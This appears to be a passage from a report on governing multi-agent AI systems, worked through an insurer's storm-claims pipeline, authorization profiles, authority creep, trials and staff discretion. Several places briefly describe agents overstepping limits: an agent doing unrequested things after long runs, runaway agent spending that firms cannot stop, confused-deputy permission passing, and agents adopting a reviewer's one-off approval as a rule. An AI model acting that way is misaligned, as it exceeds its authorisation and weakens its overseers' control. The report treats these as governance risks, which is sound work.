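In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published a template for these decisions, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The Forum wrote it with Capgemini, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, drawing on workshops and interviews with practitioners. A completed profile is a written authorisation for one deployment in one workflow. Agents that work together share a profile, so the insurer would fill in one for the whole pipeline.

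Suppose the insurer is deciding whether the pipeline may pay storm claims of up to $5,000 without a person's approval.

| Field | What the insurer might write | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Settle storm claims on home policies; no injury claims; the head of claims owns the deployment | Whether a flooded cellar counts as storm damage |
| B. Operating context | The policy database, payment tool, customers' photographs and bank details; one country | Whether customers' agents make this a cross-boundary deployment |
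| C. Authority and consequential events | May request documents; may pay up to $5,000 if the policy was in force; may not change a policy | Whether refusing a claim is "consequential" and needs a person |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment tool blocks larger sums; staff can stop all three agents at once | Whether the controls are strong enough for the harm they guard against |
| E. Evidence and promotion gates | At most 1% wrong decisions in 300 test claims; new tests before any higher limit | Why 1%, and why 300 |
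| F. Monitoring, incidents and changes | Daily payment totals; a log of every change to a model or a limit | Which unusual patterns deserve an alert |
| G. Sign-offs and review | The head of claims and a risk officer sign; review every six months | Which changes are big enough to require an earlier review |

The insurer completes the fields in stages. It first settles A to C and designs D and E, and the deployment owner and risk owner approve the draft. Engineers then build the controls, run the tests and switch on monitoring before anyone signs for live use. After launch, any increase in the pipeline's authority needs new evidence and signatures. The Forum also recommends writing down the expected benefit at the start, so the organisation can weigh it against the cost of governance.

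The most useful feature is probably that E comes before the test results. Suppose the pipeline gets 4 of the 300 test claims wrong, or 1.3%. If the insurer had not already written down 1%, its managers might easily persuade themselves that they had intended 1.3%. But the Forum gives no figure for any level of risk, so another insurer could write down 2%, pass with the same result, and have an equally complete profile.

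The Forum's rule for multi-agent systems that call one another also causes trouble here, because the called agent may use only permissions that both agents hold. This prevents confused deputies, but the triage agent can't make payments, so the assessment agent can't make them either when the triage agent calls it. The insurer could have ordinary workflow software start the assessment agent instead, or interpret the rule as covering only authority that one agent passes to another. It would need to record which it chose.

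The profile also doesn't settle disagreements about deployment. If the operations owner wants to launch before the storm season and the risk owner wants another month of tests, the Forum advises having a way to escalate the disagreement, and someone senior then has to resolve it. The Forum lists faster deployment and lower risk among the profile's intended outcomes but reports no measurements of either, so for now the profile is best treated as a well-designed record of a decision.

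### How many organisations are ready?

The available surveys contain little information on how organisations decide whether to deploy multi-agent systems. There seems to be no academic or official survey of readiness to govern interacting agents, so the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest or from the trade press.

Only about a third of organisations report mature governance of agents, according to *Agentic AI Risk Management* (2026), an online guide for risk managers. The guide attributes the figure to the consultancy McKinsey but doesn't give the sample or the wording of the question, so a reader can't tell whether "mature" means a written policy or a tested shutdown procedure. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, so it could benefit from a low figure that suggests they need advice.

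Salesforce's finding that 54% of organisations had a centralised framework with formal oversight is more specific, but Salesforce sells tools for such oversight, and organisations may not follow the frameworks they have. VentureBeat's survey of 107 enterprises covered a more concrete capability, and about one in five reported that they could not stop a runaway agent's spending. Even if the sample was random, which is doubtful, the true share could be from about 13% to 29%.

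All three figures come from organisations assessing themselves. Survey questions with checkable answers would be more informative, such as how many agents the organisation runs, who can stop each one, and when somebody last tried to stop one. An organisation that can't say how many agents it runs is probably not ready, even if it rates itself as mature.

### How a cautious pilot gains authority

An organisation can also end up running a risky system without ever deciding to. Joshi and colleagues call this authority creep and list it, along with unclear accountability, among "the dominant failure modes in practice". They cite only one article for this, by Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*.

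Saxena's article describes payment agents that gradually outgrew the rules of a cautious pilot over eighteen months. People relaxed the confirmation requirements because the system was reliable, and raised the limits because the business case was clear. In her account, every step had a sensible reason and no one made a bad decision, but no one decided on the overall change either.

Her account rests on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, and she doesn't say how many had this problem. The article also promotes a risk classification tool from the Responsible AI Institute, where she works. None of this makes the pattern implausible, but Joshi and colleagues call it "dominant", and the evidence supports only a weaker claim, such as that several people in the industry recognise it.

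Suppose the insurer's pipeline may pay out $1,000 a day without approval, and four successive changes each triple that limit. Every manager compares the new limit with the last one and sees a moderate increase, but after the fourth change the pipeline can pay out $81,000 a day.

The evidence for each step may also be weaker than it looks. If a claims officer approved every payment during the pilot, a low rate of wrong payments reflects the work of both the agents and the officer, so it is a poor reason to remove the officer. A good record on $400 claims is little evidence of how the agents will handle $4,000 claims, which are more attractive to fraudsters.

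Authority can also grow without the deployer changing anything. Saxena warns that a vendor may update a model without the institution knowing. A more capable model with the same permissions may use them in ways the old one did not.

GovTech also widened authority in stages, but it did so deliberately, and somebody there decided on each stage as a whole. A ban on gradual change would rule out this strategy, which is one of the better ones. IMDA recommends that organisations define what triggers a review, including model updates, new tools, changes in the business and falling performance. Minor changes get a light review, and material changes get a full one.

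This helps, but a series of changes can still avoid full review if each one counts as minor. The insurer could prevent this by comparing every proposed change with the last full approval instead of the current settings. If a full review is due whenever the daily limit has at least doubled since that approval, the first tripling triggers one.

Permissions that expire are another remedy. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in the Singapore case studies, runs its payroll with an agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that states which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. If she does nothing, the agent has no authority. She could still approve it every month without thinking, but each approval is a decision attributable to her.

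Joshi and colleagues suggest building this into the software, so that raising a limit counts as a rule change, which a higher authority must approve. They describe finding a formal way to do this as an open problem.

### Deploying to learn, or waiting

The argument for deploying early is that some things can only be learned in deployment. The World Economic Forum accepts that a sandbox never fully reproduces real conditions, and IMDA notes that failures between agents may appear only over time and in realistic use. Staff also get better at supervising agents by doing it. Delay also harms people the system could help, such as customers waiting on a slow claims department for money to repair their roofs.

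A small trial can be worth much more than either a full launch or no launch. Suppose the pipeline saves $20 per claim compared with staff, and each error costs $1,000, including losses to customers. The pipeline then gains a net $10 per claim at an error rate of 1%, and loses a net $20 at 4%. The insurer thinks the two rates are equally likely and handles 50,000 claims a year.

- Launching fully has an expected result of −$5 per claim, or a loss of $250,000 over the year.
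- Not launching gives zero.
- A trial on 1,000 claims has an expected cost of $5,000. If the insurer then launches only when the rate turns out to be 1%, it has an even chance of gaining $10 on each of the other 49,000 claims, which is worth $245,000. The expected gain is $240,000.

The trial is worth this much only if the insurer can see the errors. In 1,000 claims, it should find about 10 errors at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, a difference that is easy to detect. But if the errors are wrongly refused claims and only one customer in ten appeals, it will see about 1 or 4, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion. To tell the rates apart reliably, it would need people to recheck the refusals.

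The insurer must also be able to stop the trial. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system with its agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licences. That is a good result if the agent works, but a company that has cancelled its old system and reassigned its staff can't easily go back if it doesn't. Any harm from the trial must be small and reversible, especially for people who never agreed to take part.

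When these conditions fail, the case for waiting is much stronger. An insurer that wants agents to decide on urgent medical treatment shouldn't rely on learning from mistakes if a mistake means that someone goes untreated. Waiting is also sensible when better information is coming and delay does little harm, for example if a competitor is running a similar pipeline and will publish what goes wrong. Companies rarely publish their failures in useful detail, though, so the insurer may not learn much by waiting. DBS's *Agentic AI is here* takes a position in between, arguing that agents are not yet part of every decision, so banks still have time to settle their principles before "scale overtakes strategy".

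The insurer could get some of the benefits of both methods by running the pipeline alongside its staff for a few months. The pipeline and the staff would each assess every claim, but only the staff's decisions would count. This would reveal many of the agents' errors, including wrong refusals, without harming anybody. Running both costs more than either method alone, and it can't show how customers or their agents would respond to the pipeline's decisions.

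Waiting also needs an end date or a condition. If the insurer waits for NIST's multi-agent overlay, it should decide now what it will do if the overlay is still only a proposal in a year.

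## How deployment staff use their judgement

When the insurer approves its claims pipeline, no approval document covers every situation that staff will face when they run it. The rules might require a claims officer to hold any "unusual" payment, but she has to decide which payments are unusual. This room for choice, which rules leave to the person applying them, is called discretion.

### Discretion, rule-breaking and missing rules

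Suppose a person must approve every payment above $5,000, and any smaller one that looks unusual.

- An officer who holds a $900 payment because the repairer changed its bank details yesterday is using discretion. The rule asks for her judgement.
- An officer who lets a $7,000 payment through without looking, because the queue is long, is breaking the rule, even if the payment was correct.
- An officer who receives a request that no rule mentions may have the authority to decide it, but nobody has told her what would be a good reason to say yes.

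The insurer's response to a bad result should depend on how the officer made the decision. It can train an officer who used discretion poorly, find out why an officer broke a rule, and write a rule where none existed. If it punishes officers for deciding cases that no rule covered, they will learn to refuse anything unfamiliar.

Widespread rule-breaking can also mean the rules are bad. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water organisations. It treats staff's unapproved use of AI as a failure of governance more than of individual behaviour. This seems fair when an employer offers no approved tool, although employees might call the same conduct sensible discretion.

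### Lipsky's front-line workers

The best-known account of discretion at work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, about teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have a lot of discretion. They have too many cases, too little time, and vague or conflicting goals, so they develop routines and shortcuts to cope. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a city may have a policy on speeding, but drivers experience what police officers actually do.

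The insurer's reviewers fit this account fairly well. They have long queues, they must be both quick and careful, and their managers can't easily tell whether a refusal was right. But reviewers mostly rely on what the agents pass on about a customer, whereas a social worker can ask the person in front of her another question.

Lipsky's description fits engineers less well. His workers make policy one case at a time, while an engineer who sets the threshold for an "unusual" payment decides for thousands of customers at once and meets none of them. Her role is closer to writing the rules, but her colleagues may see the threshold as a technical setting and never discuss it as policy. Finding out the insurer's real policy on refunds would therefore mean checking its software settings and its reviewers' habits as well as its documents.

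### How much do staff decide case by case?

*Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (De Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos, 2026) concludes that the governance of LLM tools depends mainly on managers' decisions in context rather than on standard processes. The study used open-ended written questions because managers were too busy for the planned interviews. In January 2026, ten of the 25 managers contacted at a software organisation with about 1,200 employees replied. They supervised at least 30 of its roughly 70 projects.

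Little direct evidence supports this conclusion. One manager wrote that decisions were handled "on a case by case basis, as specific situations arise", while another had not needed to make any. A third had defined which activities allowed free use of LLMs and which needed stricter review, which is closer to a local rule. The managers all worked for one organisation and described LLM tools, mostly for testing and code, so the results may not apply to agents that hand work to one another.

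Developers of agents give a similar account. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He et al., 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. Nine described agents as too new to have established practices or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement and their experience with other kinds of software. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, so having such structures doesn't guarantee that developers find them useful for agents. The researchers recruited people who had already worked on risks, so the average developer may be less aware of them.

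Larger surveys are consistent with this but less informative. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, and only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. This figure doesn't show whether staff in the other organisations were improvising or following an ordinary IT policy.

### Five decisions that staff make

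Staff choose which tools an agent gets. One IBM developer's agent could use a confidential sales database or Google Search, but never both, because the search engine was not approved to receive the data. In one of the 20 organisations where Pan and colleagues interviewed developers, an agent that investigated faults could write reports for engineers but not change live systems. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights. But twelve of the IBM developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance.

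These choices can have wider effects when agents are linked. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts. One, who worked in healthcare, pointed out that an employee with access to patient records can create an agent with the same access and share it with a colleague who has none. The employee has then effectively decided who may see the records, perhaps without realising it.

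Staff also decide when an agent should ask for approval and how closely to read its requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and shipping the generated code unread after it passed a test. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied leave less to judgement in the moment. A model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts see all the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others.

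Deciding what counts as an anomaly seems to be the least systematic of these decisions. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live and noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent started doing things he had not asked for. Run length would be a poor sign in the claims pipeline, where an agent may run for a long time because it is waiting for another agent. The misdated storm claim went through quickly and looked normal. Security staff deal with anomalies every day, but the research on them is less direct. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports 25 interviews with people in security operations about LLMs in general, including the risk of relying on LLMs too much.

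When an agent goes wrong, someone must decide whether to correct it or stop it. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so she stopped it, rewrote her instructions and started again. Restarting is harder in a multi-agent system because other agents may have already used the faulty result. It may also be unclear which agent to stop. One practitioner in Elsayed and Jones's study asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?"

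Finally, staff must decide whom to tell about a problem. An IBM developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. The other team did not consider the weakness a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it. Fifteen of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks in parts that others had built or that they saw as outside their job. Public bodies can have the same difficulty. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which combines a literature review with interviews with civil servants, finds that agents put more strain on oversight that relies on separate compliance units and one-off approvals. A reviewer who notices a bad handoff may not know which unit is responsible for it.

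Most of this evidence comes from software developers, and much of it from people using coding assistants, so it may not apply to claims reviewers, who can't quickly test whether a refund is fair. Elsayed and Jones do discuss chains of agents, but they mainly report what governance staff worry about, and they work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

### An unusual refund that no rule covers

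Suppose a customer tells the insurer that she demolished her garage four years ago and has paid $450 a year to insure it ever since. She wants her $1,800 back. The complaints agent recommends a full refund because there was no garage left to insure, and the billing agent agrees. The insurer's refund rules cover cancelled policies and billing mistakes, but not this situation. She was supposed to report changes to the property under the policy, and she didn't. The request goes to a reviewer who may approve refunds of up to $5,000.

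The reviewer first has to judge how much the agents' agreement reduces the chance of a mistake. Suppose one in five of the complaints agent's refund recommendations is wrong, and the billing agent agrees with 95% of the right ones. If it agrees with only 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement reduces the chance of a wrong refund from 20% to about 3%. If it agrees with 80% of the wrong ones, the chance falls only to about 17%. The 17% figure is more realistic if the two agents share a model, because Reid and colleagues warn that they may then share its flaws. The reviewer should also check whether the billing agent saw the complaints agent's recommendation before giving its own.

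Even two independent agents couldn't settle the question by agreeing, because the insurer has not decided what it owes such customers. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes sessions in which specialised agents discuss a decision, but holds that a session creates no authority by itself and that authority stays with the responsible person or organisation.

The reviewer has two precedents, which lead to different refunds. The insurer once gave a customer who had sold his car a refund back to the date of the sale, but it gave another customer, who had forgotten to cancel a duplicate policy, a refund for only the last 30 days. Following the car case would give the garage owner $1,800, and following the duplicate policy case would give her about $37. Either precedent may be a poor guide if the person who approved it was just clearing a queue. Salerno and colleagues similarly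 point out that repeated approvals of permissions may reflect fatigue rather than a preference.

Her decision may also become a precedent. If 400 other customers are insuring buildings that no longer exist, treating them all the same way would cost $720,000. The agents might start taking her approval as the rule if they can read past cases.

The insurer has reason to wait, because it would find it hard to recover the $1,800 from the customer once it had paid. A refusal is easier to reverse, since the insurer can still pay later unless she has given up by then. Keeping the request open and telling her so leaves the insurer free to pay or refuse.

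Escalation would send the question to someone who can decide it for every customer in this position. How long this takes depends on who receives the question. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms* (2026), based on 23 interviews with chief data officers and a workshop with 31, identifies a steering committee as currently the most important mechanism for governing AI. Such committees typically meet monthly or quarterly, which is often enough for policy changes but too slow for one customer's refund.

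Professional norms conflict too. A claims handler would think it fair to pay, because the customer got nothing for her money. A financial controller would want proof of the demolition first. Both would probably agree that the reviewer shouldn't approve a payment she can't explain.

The car case and fair dealing favour paying now, while reversibility and escalation favour waiting. The reviewer could ask for proof of the demolition, hold the payment, and send the head of claims the general question and both past cases. She should ask for an answer within two working days and tell the customer when to expect a decision. This seems best because a short delay does little harm and nobody knows how many similar customers there are. For a $40 refund, she would do better to pay at once and record that the payment sets no precedent.

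If the head of claims doesn't reply in time, the reviewer should decide for herself, since the amount is within her authority. Otherwise, difficult requests can be escalated and never answered.

### What might help staff decide well

No study seems to have tested whether any of the following measures improves the decisions of people who supervise interacting agents. Apart from some tests on agents, the support for these measures comes from interviews and advice.

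A decision record preserves the reasons for a choice. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes that it include the participants, the information they considered, the relevant policy, the arguments, any dissent, how confident people were, the approvals required and the outcome. For the garage refund, the reasons and the dissent would be most useful, because an ordinary log would show that the reviewer paid $1,800 but not that she doubted the duplicate-policy case was comparable. But if a full record takes five minutes, writing one for each of the day's 40 requests would take more than three hours. The insurer could reserve full records for decisions that no rule covers.

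*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) built a four-agent process for handling orders, deliberately included failures, and analysed the agents' recorded events. It then asked 18 practitioners how useful the analysis seemed. Eleven of them were beginners with AI or had no experience with it, and a favourable rating would not show that the analysis improved their decisions.

Giving staff the authority to stop agents is common advice. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is aimed at small and medium-sized companies, includes a kill switch, escalation rules, and named business and technical owners in its minimum set of measures. But staff may be reluctant to use a switch if doing so counts against them. If the insurer judges reviewers by how many claims they close, every pause hurts their record, even if nobody reprimands them. Time pressure led nine of the 35 IBM developers to put off work on reducing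 risks. The insurer could leave paused time out of its targets and accept some false alarms, because if every stop turns out to have been necessary, staff are probably stopping the agents too rarely.

The insurer could test this by leaving paused time out of one team's targets but not another's, and comparing how many planted errors each team stops.

Researchers have tested a named safety lead only in teams of agents, where the lead could change any part of the work. Nobody knows whether human teams would respond the same way. The IBM interviews suggest that authority matters for people too, since the developer's team knew the other team's tool had a weakness but could not make them fix it. A safety lead at the insurer would need authority over the handoffs between agents, whichever team built them.

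Staff can turn a difficult decision into a local rule that guides later ones. If the head of claims decides that refunds for demolished buildings go back two years, reviewers no longer have to argue each case from the beginning. Johnson and Naimi's experiments give some reason to keep such rules specific, although they tested instructions for agents, not for staff. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the research literature, lists as an open issue how developers should set, approve and revise safety and authority requirements.

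A rule written after an incident can easily be too broad. If one customer lies about a garage, the insurer might demand a demolition permit from everyone, including people whose sheds never needed one. Recording the reason for the rule and a review date would make the rule easier to correct. The insurer must also give the new rule to the agents. If only the reviewers know about the two-year limit, the complaints agent will keep recommending four years, and reviewers will have to overrule it every time.
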